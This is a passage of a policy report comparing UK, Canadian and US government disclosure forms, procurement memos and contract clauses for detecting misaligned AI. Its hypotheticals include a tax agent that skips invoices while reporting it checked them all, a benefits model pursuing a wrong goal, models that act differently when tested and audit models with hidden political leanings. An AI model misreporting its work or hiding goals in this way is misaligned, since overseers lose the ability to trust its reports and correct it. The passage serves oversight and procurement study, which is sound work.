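Departments can withhold information from a published record on roughly the same grounds as under the Freedom of Information Act. The UK government suggests that officials imagine writing a full internal version and then receiving a request for it under the Act. They should publish what they would release, and remove or soften any parts they would black out. If they couldn't even confirm that the tool exists, they shouldn't publish a record, though the government expects such cases to be rare.

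The government usually recommends giving less detail. A department might describe the kind of data a tool uses without naming the datasets, or summarise how the tool works without describing its architecture. Where a whole field is exempt, the government recommends writing "EXEMPT" with a reason. Its sample entry omits how a department used each dataset for training, validation and testing, which a reader looking for goal misgeneralization would want to know.

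A marked exemption shows that the department has withheld something. But officials who write a vaguer answer instead don't have to mark it, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the department is withholding information or doesn't have it. That makes it harder to treat silence as a warning sign, as the unraveling argument requires.

Commercial secrecy raises similar problems. The UK government warns departments against applying the exemption for it too broadly, and wants them to tell suppliers in the invitation to tender that they will have to be open about their tools. If a supplier still hesitates, the government mostly recommends persuasion in its guide. Officials should ask their commercial contact, explain why transparency matters and go through the questions with the supplier to show that general answers won't expose intellectual property. They can also check the contract and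 bring in specialists.

This may work with a merely cautious supplier, but it doesn't help when a reseller or integrator never received the developer's test results. For a tool with several suppliers, the guide recommends describing which company was responsible for which part. Readers would then at least know where the missing information might be.

Departments also have some reason to be careful about what they disclose. The guide warns that a record may attract press attention and recommends that senior leaders and the communications team approve it first. Their review could catch mistakes, but it also lets people responsible for the department's reputation remove embarrassing information about an agent's failures.

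No law requires departments to publish ATRS records, so the government enforces the standard mainly through its control of digital spending. Murray told Parliament that a team seeking money for a tool within scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) is less strict. It requires teams going through the spending process to explain how they will meet the commitment only if officials have rated the request high-risk or marked it for control, and answering "no" doesn't lead to automatic rejection. Murray spoke a year after that guidance appeared, so practice may have become stricter. Either way, teams face no sanction for publishing an uninformative record.

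### Questions about suppliers' own use of AI

A department can also end up relying on AI that it never chose to buy, for example when a contractor it pays to answer letters or run a help desk hands some of the work to an AI agent. The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note for central government departments and many of their agencies, addresses this possibility. It replaced a 2024 note and, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, updated the terminology without changing the policy.

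The earlier note, the UK government's *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024), warned that AI was becoming more common in the delivery of "non-AI" services. It suggested that buyers require suppliers to declare such use and give details, so that buyers can investigate or change the contract. The current note contains sample disclosure questions that buyers may include in an invitation to tender.

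Buyers don't have to ask these questions, and the government advises them not to score the answers. Burges Salmon's *Improving transparency of AI use in public procurement* explains that this is because suppliers are free to use AI, and buyers shouldn't discriminate against them for saying so. When answers aren't scored, a contractor has less reason to hide its use of an agent, but it earns no extra points for describing the agent's tests and failures in detail instead of just naming the product. Buyers can add their own scored questions if they are relevant to the contract, which could include a request for a named test report.

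### The UK's questions for project teams

The most detailed British questions are in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for teams that build, buy or run AI. Suppliers and the public do not fill it in. The toolkit has questions in nine categories, including finance, fairness, security and technical robustness, and a workbook for recording the risks a team finds. Departments can also share their risks with the Government Digital Service, which encourages them to keep a central log.

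Several robustness questions come close to covering goal misgeneralization. Teams should consider whether a system works as intended "when encountering unexpected situations and data", and whether its training included conditions that mimic natural drift (gradual change in the data it receives). In the benefits office, the first question could lead someone to test complicated claims under the new eligibility rules. Other questions are about whether outside suppliers' components are robust in the setting where the department uses them, and what the team will do if those components fail.

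Other questions in the toolkit relate to oversight gaps. They cover who is ultimately accountable for the system's outputs, whether there is an incident response plan, and whether staff can raise serious concerns through a whistleblowing policy. If a person is supposed to supervise the system, the team should check that they have the expertise and information to do so effectively. The team should also check whether its procedures would deal with a fault quickly enough. These questions go further than the human review field on an ATRS record because they cover whether supervision would work, not just who does it.

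None of the toolkit's questions is about a model that behaves differently when tested or misreports its own work. A team could still raise deception risk, since the government describes the list as a starting point.

Teams then score each risk by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, and 3 means 20% to 50%. The invented numbers from the procurement example show how evidence would change the score. Suppose a team gives a serious hidden problem an impact of 4.

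| What the team has learned | Chance of a problem | Likelihood | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| "Yes, there is human oversight" | 9.9% | 2 | 8 |
| Clean test report | 4% | 1 | 4 |
| Any other return to the request for a report | 28% | 3 | 12 |

If evaluation awareness raised the chance of a problem after a clean report to 8.3%, as in the earlier variation on this example, the report would not change the likelihood of 2 or the score of 8.

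The hard part is choosing the probability. The government acknowledges that there is little historical data on AI risks, and suggests combining past records such as bug frequency, measures of the model's accuracy, expert judgement, and experiments during early trials. For the benefits model, the past records and accuracy measures would probably point to a low likelihood, because the model handled the old claims well. The team would need an expert who knew about goal misgeneralization, or a trial that included cases that exposed the problem, to reach a higher figure.

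### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's AIA is more structured and gives the person completing it less discretion. Departments must complete it under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets rules for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Administrative decisions are official decisions about someone's case, such as an application for a benefit or permit. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer has a point value.

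| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

Nearly two-thirds of the risk points therefore depend on the data and on the decision's effects. The data questions include personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy. The impact questions cover people's rights, health, finances and privacy, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Reversibility matters for oversight because it affects how much damage a misaligned system could do before someone corrects it. But the answers depend on the kind of decision, so they would be the same for an aligned model and a misaligned one.

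The algorithm section includes questions about whether the algorithm can produce an explanation of how it reaches its outputs, whether it will keep learning in use, and how it uses protected characteristics such as race or sex. The question about continued learning is relevant to misalignment because a system that keeps learning can change after officials have approved it. But that question wouldn't reveal the problem with the benefits model, which learned the wrong goal before the office started using it.

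In the system section, departments describe what the system can do, who developed and configured it, and who is accountable for it. A Government of Canada wiki copy of the questions has separate entries for the developer and for whoever configured the system. The department can name itself or another federal institution in either entry, and can also name another government or a non-government third party as the developer. A department that writes its own prompts for a company's model could record both contributions. This matters because a prompt alone can introduce goal misgeneralization, as it did with Gopher.

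The same copy has a category for workflow automation, which would fit many agents. It defines content generation in terms of sorting, personalising and serving content to suit a context, which is an awkward fit for a chatbot that writes new text.

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for data quality, privacy and procedural fairness. Procedural fairness includes audit trails, reasons produced by the system and ways to appeal. Audit trails would help investigators find out what an agent did. Reasons produced by the system are less reliable evidence because the model writes them. The benefits model's refusal letters also gave reasons and cited the proper regulation.

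The government recommends that a team with varied expertise complete the form and be ready to supply documentary evidence on request. The department answers once at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, when it must also publish the final results. An earlier version of the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had around 80 questions and a stated minimum completion time of 35 minutes.

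### How the answers become an impact level

The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points, the government deducts 15% from that score. It then divides the result by 169 and assigns one of four levels: Level I for up to 25%, Level II for 26% to 50%, Level III for 51% to 75%, and Level IV for anything higher. The following cases are hypothetical.

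| Case | Raw score | After any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitigation below 80% | 90 | 90 | 53% | III |
| Same risks, mitigation at least 80% | 90 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| Highest risk on every system and algorithm question, nothing elsewhere | 32 | 32 | 19% | I |
| All answers known, mitigation below 80% | 88 | 88 | 52% | III |
| Same system, but 4 risk points unknown | 84 | 84 | 49.7% | II |

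A department gets the full 15% deduction if it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 points, and no deduction otherwise. A department could reach 62 without earning any of the 10 points for consultation. The deduction moves a project with a raw score between 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

Real projects also score points in other areas, so the system and algorithm questions can affect the final level. Together, these questions can add at most 32 points, or 19 percentage points. Each level spans about 25 percentage points, so even the worst possible answers could raise a project by no more than one level.

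The rule for unknown answers is more worrying. The Government of Canada tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

That matters most when a department buys from a vendor that, like many in Kuehnert and colleagues' study, knows little about the underlying model. The department could score lower than one whose vendor answers every question and reveals a risk. In the table, four missing points are enough to change the level. If the form instead gave unknown risks the highest score, departments would have a reason to press vendors for answers, although some would then score higher because nobody could give them the information.

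### What the Directive requires at each level

The level determines some of the safeguards the Directive requires. For every system, departments must consult their lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor its outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other requirements, including those for peer review and human involvement in decisions, become stricter as the level rises. A few unknown answers could therefore affect how closely outside experts examine a system and how much of the decision a person has to make.

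Peer review is the part of the Canadian process most likely to involve someone who could recognise misalignment. Government of Canada (2025) guidance allows reviewers from federal, provincial or municipal government, universities, civil society groups or outside companies. They need relevant experience or education and a suitable security clearance. A reviewer who had worked on alignment audits might ask for the benefits model's results on complicated claims even if the questionnaire had not prompted the department to test them.

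A reviewer can do much more with access to the system. The Government of Canada advises departments to consider early whether licences or trade secrets would limit their ability to access and test proprietary software. The Directive also covers this issue. Access to a finished product would let a reviewer try new cases, but might not let them examine the model's internal activity or retrain it, which the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' study could do.

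All these safeguards apply only if the system has a role in an administrative decision. An agent that writes code or organises a department's files would normally need neither an AIA nor an ATRS record. A public chatbot that only explains official guidance needs an ATRS record in the UK because it interacts with the public, but it would probably fall outside the Canadian Directive because it makes no decisions.

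Departments must also keep a published AIA up to date by reviewing it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. This requirement may not cover every change that matters for misalignment. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's purpose or features, and the new model may have learned a different goal. The UK's risk toolkit does list an update to the underlying model as one occasion when a team might reassess its risks.

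## What US federal buyers must request from AI vendors

US federal agencies have no standard questionnaire like Canada's. OMB tells them what evidence to collect from vendors and what rights to put in their contracts, and each agency words its own questions. An agency could therefore learn about misalignment from documents the vendor supplies before the award, or from its own tests under the contract afterwards.

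OMB has already replaced these rules once. In 2024, under President Biden, it issued M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. M-24-10 required minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, and M-24-18 with *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025).

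### Safeguards for high-impact AI

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as sensitive government information.

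The benefits model would clearly count as high-impact if it decided claims by itself. If it only drafted recommendations, the agency would have to judge whether officials' decisions were based mainly on them. An agency that overestimated how carefully its staff read the drafts might wrongly classify the model as not high-impact. The UK's test is broader here because it covers tools that only sort or score cases for someone else to decide. But the US definition covers actions as well as decisions, and it lists sensitive information among the interests it protects. An internal agent that works on sensitive files could therefore count as high-impact even though it would normally need neither an ATRS record nor an AIA.

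Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions. If the agency can't see the vendor's code, model or data, it has to test from the outside, for example by sending queries and examining the outputs. It must also complete an AI impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and possible effects on people. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk.

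Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for changes in its performance and operating conditions. It must also train the people who operate it, seek feedback from users, and give people a way to appeal decisions. An agency could test for misalignment as part of these practices, but they don't require it. For example, the reviewer of the benefits model might check a sample of complicated claims, or only confirm that last year's accuracy figure is correct.

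M-25-21 also requires suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. In the benefits office, a fail-safe could send certain claims straight to a caseworker. It would work best if it relied on facts in the file, such as the number of past employers, because a model that has learned to close cases quickly may not flag complicated ones. OMB leaves such details to the agency and doesn't limit the number of cases per human supervisor.

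An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by explaining in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency with too few staff to keep a human in the loop, as Rojas described at the Agriculture Department, might cite the second reason. The agency must report its waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them. A waiver of human oversight would be unusually informative because the agency would be admitting an oversight gap in writing. An agency that claims to have oversight but assigns one official to thousands of cases doesn't have to disclose that gap.

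### Contract terms on testing and new features

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025 onwards, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. It exempts common commercial products with embedded AI. OMB tells agencies to decide whether a product is exempt by considering whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses that don't involve AI. A word processor that corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but not one that people buy mainly for its AI. An office suite could be exempt at first and lose the exemption as its vendor adds AI agents, so an agency that checks only at purchase may miss the change.

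Early in a purchase, agencies must identify the foreseeable uses of a system and judge, as far as practicable, whether any are likely to be high-impact. If so, they must tell vendors what documentation the agency will need, and OMB gives the example of enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment. Agencies should also seek demonstrations that closely resemble real working conditions, and they must test the products on offer as much as practicable before choosing one.

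The contract terms are firmer about the agency's right to test than about what the vendor must do.

| Contract term | Strength of OMB's instruction |
| --- | --- |
| The agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the system | Required |
| The agency's independent tests use data that the agency has defined | Required |
| The vendor can't access that data, which closely resembles data from real use | Recommended |
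| The vendor allows access and time for testing, or runs the tests itself and reports detailed results | Required |
| The contract describes the vendor's own testing procedures | Required |
| The vendor monitors the system and corrects unacceptable behaviour | Encouraged |
| The vendor meets performance standards before releasing a new version, or restores the old one | Encouraged |
| The vendor gives notice before adding AI features | Agencies should consider it where relevant |

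The recommendation on test data is the most useful of these for detecting goal misgeneralization. Suppose the benefits office tests its model on 1,000 of last year's files, of which 10 are complicated. A model that mishandles all 10 and gets the rest right scores 99%. If the eligibility rules then change so that 200 of every 1,000 claims are complicated, the same model scores 80% on a fresh sample. It would meet a contract's 95% accuracy requirement on the old files but not on the new ones. An agency therefore has to update its test files when its caseload changes.

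How often the office tests the system also matters. OMB suggests evaluating a system quarterly or twice a year, depending on the program. If the office receives 1,000 claims a week, the model could mishandle about 2,600 before a quarterly test and 5,200 before a twice-yearly one. Appeals might reveal the problem sooner, but only if enough claimants challenged their refusals.

Keeping the test files from the vendor stops it from training on them. This is difficult when the model runs on the vendor's servers, since the agency has to send the files there to get an answer. Realistic files may make the model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, as OpenAI's work with real conversations suggests.

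If the vendor does the testing, the agency must watch closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, where practicable. This is a much stronger check than asking whether the vendor has tested its product, and it would make it harder for the vendor to submit only the best of several runs.

The requirements for new features are weaker. A vendor might add a tool that lets a chatbot send emails or alter records, which would turn it into an agent and greatly increase the harm it could do. The agency would hear about this in advance only if its contract required notice. Even then, a vendor that replaced the underlying model without changing the features might not consider that a new feature.

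### What agencies request about language models

In December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, supplied the fixed list of documents for large language models that both April 2025 memoranda lack. It implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

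M-26-04 covers every language model an agency procures, for any use, including models inside other software. Models under a free open-source licence are exempt, but OMB still wants agencies to do some checking before using them. Agencies must request the first four items below in every solicitation. They can request the others if they need more information, and OMB notes that they may want to do so for models that serve the public.

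| Item | What the vendor supplies | When agencies ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable use policy | Appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product | Always |
| Model, system or data cards | Summary of training, risks, safeguards and test scores | Always |
| User resources | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help | Always |
| Feedback channel | A way to report outputs that violate the principles | Always |
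| Training and configuration | Work on factual accuracy, system prompts, filters, red teaming for bias, training abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign rules | If needed |
| Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy | If needed |
| Controls for the agency | Tools for adjusting the model, comparing outputs and citing sources | If needed |
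| Third-party modifications | Prompts, filters, further training and other controls added by a vendor that didn't develop the model | If needed |

Vendors can easily satisfy most of the minimum request. An acceptable use policy covers what the customer may do, so it contains little about what the model might do unprompted. User guides may include sensible advice on an agent's permissions, but a vendor would supply the same guide whether or not its model was misaligned. A general email inbox is enough for the feedback channel. If staff discovered that an agent had claimed to check invoices it never opened, they could report it there.

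The cards are more promising, because a developer's system card may include the results of tests for deception. But OMB asks for "model, system, and/or data cards", and notes that few vendors produce all three. Because the minimum request sets no standard for what a card contains, a vendor could comply with a short model card that lists only benchmark scores, or with a long card full of alarming results.

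The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it sees a user's request, is one of the best items in the longer list. OMB wants to know how the model is instructed to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An official reading the prompt might also find the cause of a misplaced goal, since worked examples in a prompt were enough to give Gopher one. If the benefits vendor's prompt contained ten examples of quick settlements and none of a claim that needed more evidence, an attentive reader could spot the imbalance before the model handled any cases.

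The request about third-party modifications matters because a developer's published test results describe the model before an integrator changes it. To decide how far to rely on those results, an agency needs to know what the integrator changed. The integrator normally has this information, so the request is easier to answer than one about the original training data.

OMB's questions about filters and red teaming, as framed, are less useful for revealing misalignment risk. Filters block output such as instructions for making weapons, but a wrongful refusal letter contains nothing they would flag as dangerous. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. It could include giving an agent an impossible task and checking whether it lies about finishing, but M-26-04 mentions it only as protection against bias.

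Honesty benchmarks may measure deception risk less directly than they appear to. OMB describes scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. A model could score well by admitting that it doesn't know a historical date, yet still misreport its own work as an agent. To check for such misreporting, the tax authority would need a test in which the agent fails to open some invoices and then has to write its morning report. An agency could reasonably request this test under the truth-seeking principle, because a false report is an untruthful answer about facts. OMB doesn't suggest it, and vendors that follow its examples will probably send scores from question-and-answer tests.

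OMB also tells agencies to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. However, footnote 12 allows agencies to use the disclosures "more broadly in the evaluation of offers" if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. For example, the tax authority could announce that it will award points for evidence that an agent accurately reports what it has done. A vendor whose system card contained a suitable test could then earn those points.

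This would create the penalty for silence that the theory of unraveling requires, but the agency has to think of it before advertising the contract. The footnote also concerns the use of disclosures that the agency already receives under M-26-04, so it doesn't clearly let the agency demand more. For a test report outside the two principles, the agency would do better to rely on M-25-22, which requires the contract to set out the vendor's testing procedures, whatever they test for.

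### Resellers, secrets and enforcement

A vendor may be unable to provide what M-26-04 asks for. OMB acknowledges that agencies often buy through resellers, integrators and platform operators, and that the information they can get depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. It tells agencies to take this into account when they apply the rules, but they must still obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies with the principles. A reseller can probably meet the minimum by forwarding the developer's public documents, but it may have nothing to add about how the model behaves with the agency's prompts and tools.

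OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical values set during training. This protects trade secrets and reduces the risk of theft, but it also rules out some of the more thorough audits, such as those that retrain the model. An agency could instead ask the developer to let a trusted outside auditor run these audits and share the report, although OMB doesn't propose this.

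OMB says agencies should identify the relevant requests in the contract as material to eligibility and payment. This makes it easier for an agency to terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The False Claims Act also allows the government to recover triple damages from companies that knowingly make material false statements to get paid. A vendor therefore has good reason not to invent a test result, but less reason to run a difficult test, since it would have to disclose a bad result or take the legal risk of hiding it.

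Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and should do so before using an option to extend a contract. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. If the memo expires, the terms would presumably remain in existing contracts, but OMB would no longer require them in new ones.

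Military departments must follow M-26-04 for their ordinary systems. National security systems, which include those for intelligence and for command of military forces, are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. M-25-22 excludes AI that agencies buy as a component of such a system, and it doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies. OMB points to separate defence and intelligence policies that govern these uses, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But OMB's minimum request doesn't cover some of the systems in which a misaligned agent could do the most damage.

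### The argument over neutrality

People disagree about whether ideological neutrality belongs in a contract. OMB presents it as a matter of trust, saying that models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that produce reliable answers free from harmful ideological bias. There is a good case for this, because people of every political view pay for government services and have to use them. One model may also answer questions for many agencies, so a political slant would appear in thousands of answers, and a person who saw only one would be unlikely to notice it. The order still lets users ask for a partisan argument, and it lets developers build in partisan judgements if users can readily see them.

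A test for political slant can also reveal misalignment. An agency that bought one of the AuditBench models with pro-Russian leanings would get a system pursuing an aim that nobody there intended. OMB suggests tests with pairs of politically oriented prompts, which might expose such a preference. It also asks for the vendor's methodology, which is valuable because the choice of method made a big difference in AuditBench.

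Critics mostly accept that the government should test for bias, but they object that nobody has defined neutrality well enough to put it in a contract. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, who leads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, considers the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants models evaluated for bias. But she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and she worries that officials could use the phrase to reject models whose content they dislike.

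Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised a similar concern about officials using vague language to coerce a vendor. Some of the largest technology companies also objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in GSA's June 2026 draft clause, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA softened the clause in its final version, dropping the list of principles and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles on request, and the government can still test for unsolicited ideological content. Will reported that Anex-Ries called the result "a better balance", with less opportunity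 for political misuse.

Vague criteria also discourage disclosure, because a developer has less reason to look for a small political slant if it can't predict how an agency will judge it. Agencies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing their test prompts and how much slant they consider acceptable. Truthfulness is easier to measure than slant, at least for questions with known answers.

Neither principle covers the benefits model's fault, which is that it closes complicated claims too quickly. The model could do this while answering every question about the regulations truthfully and showing no political preference. An agency that treated a good result under M-26-04 as a general safety check would miss the fault.

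### GSA's clause on notice, testing and suspension

GSA's contract clause gives the government rights that continue after the purchase. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an exception to its acquisition rules that contracting officers can use immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will reported that officers may also choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a November update to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a vendor shouldn't be able to block a government test by citing its standard licence.

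It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. Unlike M-25-22, it expressly covers document and productivity tools with such features. It normally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems. So if a company answering an agency's letters used an AI agent on its own systems to draft them, the agency might have no rights over that agent unless the contracting officer had written them into the contract. M-25-22 does tell agencies to consider whether to require vendors to disclose such use.

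Contractors have seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces the model's performance or truthfulness. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects found. The phrase "behavioural constraints" is the most relevant to misalignment, because it would plausibly cover an update that made an agent more likely to exceed its permissions or ignore an instruction to stop.

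The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose a developer updates the tax authority's agent on 1 March, and the agent starts skipping 100 of the 300 invoices it should check each night while reporting that it checked them all. The contractor notices on 21 March and reports the change on 28 March, within the deadline. By then the agent has skipped about 2,700 invoices. If the developer knows about the fault but never tells the contractor, the seven days may never begin.

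The seven-day rule is harder to apply to a fault that was there from the beginning. The benefits model doesn't change when the eligibility rules do, so a contractor that discovered the model's fault could reasonably say it had nothing to report. GSA could cover such faults by requiring notice of newly discovered behaviour as well as of changes.

GSA treats model replacement, which contractors can foresee, separately from other changes. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. An agency could run the same difficult cases through both and compare the results. The UK and Canadian forms have no equivalent requirement.

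When another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava cites Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. Even if a contractor waited the full five business days, an agency would have had about 54 days before the retirement. That is enough for a 30-day comparison if the successor is available promptly and the agency has its test cases ready.

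The right to test is the strongest part of the clause because it means the agency does not have to rely on the vendor's answers. Will reported that the government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". Those other factors could include deception or goal misgeneralization. The contractor must make best efforts to provide tools for testing the product as the agency has deployed and configured it, so the results reflect the agency's own prompts and permissions.

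Agencies still need the people, data and tools to run such tests, and many offices may lack them. Automation won't entirely solve this, because an automated summary can omit important evidence, as it did in Treutlein and colleagues' audit. An agency that uses its right to test should have someone read a sample of the transcripts as well as the summary score.

For agents, GSA also requires access to a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the sources the agent retrieved, the choices it made between models, and human reviewers' access, together with an administrative audit trail. The tax authority could use these records to compare the morning report with what the agent did overnight. If the agent reported checking 300 invoices but had opened only 200 according to the log, an official could see the problem without any theory of deception. GSA sensibly cautions in the clause that the summary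 is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but the agent's actions matter more here and are easier to verify.

The requirement applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If the product can't provide a required capability at the time of award, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. Zava recommends retrieving one summary during the pilot to see what is missing. If the agency finds no record of opened files, it could still require such a record before giving the agent access to real payments.

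If a serious fault shows up in a test or a log, the government can suspend its use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which might have led to arguments about whether a performance issue existed. An agency can now act on suspicion, which is useful when the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous. To stop an AI agent quickly, the agency also needs a technical way to cut off the agent's access, which it should set up and test in advance. The agency needs a fallback too, because an office with no other way to process claims will hesitate to switch the model off.

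Suspending an agent won't reverse what it has already done, and investigators may need the system intact to find out why it acted that way. When a contract ends, the clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that ends a contract over suspected misalignment should first tell the contractor in writing to preserve the system, or the contractor may have to destroy the model investigators need.

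## What vendors write when buyers ask

Each federal agency words its own requests to vendors, so the replies are hard to compare. US state and local governments share one form, the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, and Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed copies.

The GovAI Coalition exists because vendors were reluctant to answer questions. When the City of San José asked companies about privacy and data use in 2023, they were hesitant, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Staff in other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November. They published the FactSheet in March 2024. Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* reports that members who asked for it alone struggled at first to get vendors to complete it, but did better once they acted together and pooled the answers in a registry. Vendors that join the registry pledge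 to "complete and maintain" a FactSheet for the AI systems they intend to sell to governments, according to the coalition's sign-up form.

### The questions on the FactSheet

An early version of the form had 23 fields, counting the names of the vendor and the product. The current template, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, adds one on data protection. Many of the fields are plain description, such as the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and the regulations that apply to it. These five come closest to misalignment:

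| Field | Part of the question | What the benefits office could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | "Under what conditions has the system been tested?" | Whether the vendor tried complicated claims |
| Robustness | "How does the AI system handle outliers?" | Whether unusual claims go to a caseworker |
| Poor conditions | "What conditions does the model perform poorly under?" | Whether the vendor has seen the model mishandle some claims |
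| Update procedure | "Will the user have a choice in moving to the updated model" | Whether the office can keep the model it tested |
| Monitoring | Can outputs "be overwritten by a human" | Whether staff can reverse a refusal |

The coalition also asks, in two places, whether overwritten decisions feed back into the system to calibrate it. This could help a good deal in the benefits office, because each wrongful refusal that a caseworker reverses would give the model an example of a complicated claim handled properly, which its original training mostly lacked. But staff can only reverse the refusals they look at. If they review only the claims that the model marks as difficult, the corrections will leave out the ones it closed too quickly, and the vendor could still truthfully answer "yes".

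The monitoring question suits tools that make recommendations or predictions. The coalition's examples of "problems in usage" are false positives, false negatives, bias, hallucinations, and quality issues such as poor translations. If an agent sends a payment or deletes a file, nobody can simply overwrite that action. The question about how agencies can flag problems suits agents better, because the coalition suggests describing ways to "retroactively review past system actions", and a vendor could mention its activity logs there. No question covers tests for deception or whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

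The form also lets vendors be vague about which model they use. It requires only a "general description", and the coalition gives "large language model" as an example. A buyer who gets that answer can't tell which developer's system card to read.

An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a sample response from a fictitious company whose software classifies sounds. The technical answers, which the coalition took from an IBM sample, are quite good. The company names the training dataset, gives three performance scores and admits that nobody has evaluated the bias that might come from training mostly on voices and music. The answers about oversight are much weaker, and a vendor that followed them would have said little specific about it. Asked about monitoring, the company replies that the system can be monitored and that a person can overwrite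 its decisions. Asked how a city could flag problems, it describes a web portal with graphs of the system's effect on "transit performance", which has no obvious connection with classifying sounds or reporting problems.

### What 39 completed forms contained

Kuehnert and colleagues scored the completed FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial information, and 3 means specific information. Two researchers scored each answer separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They also interviewed vendors and officials for about 20 hours in total.

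Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for. Of the 39, 16 got the top score on use and its limits, for example by saying clearly that a tool supports permit applications or detects urban blight. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven the highest. One low-scoring vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but didn't say what the images showed. A vendor in the middle group said its permit-review tool was trained on old project files from municipal permitting departments, but didn't name the municipalities. A city with unusual building rules would need that information to judge the risk of goal misgeneralization.

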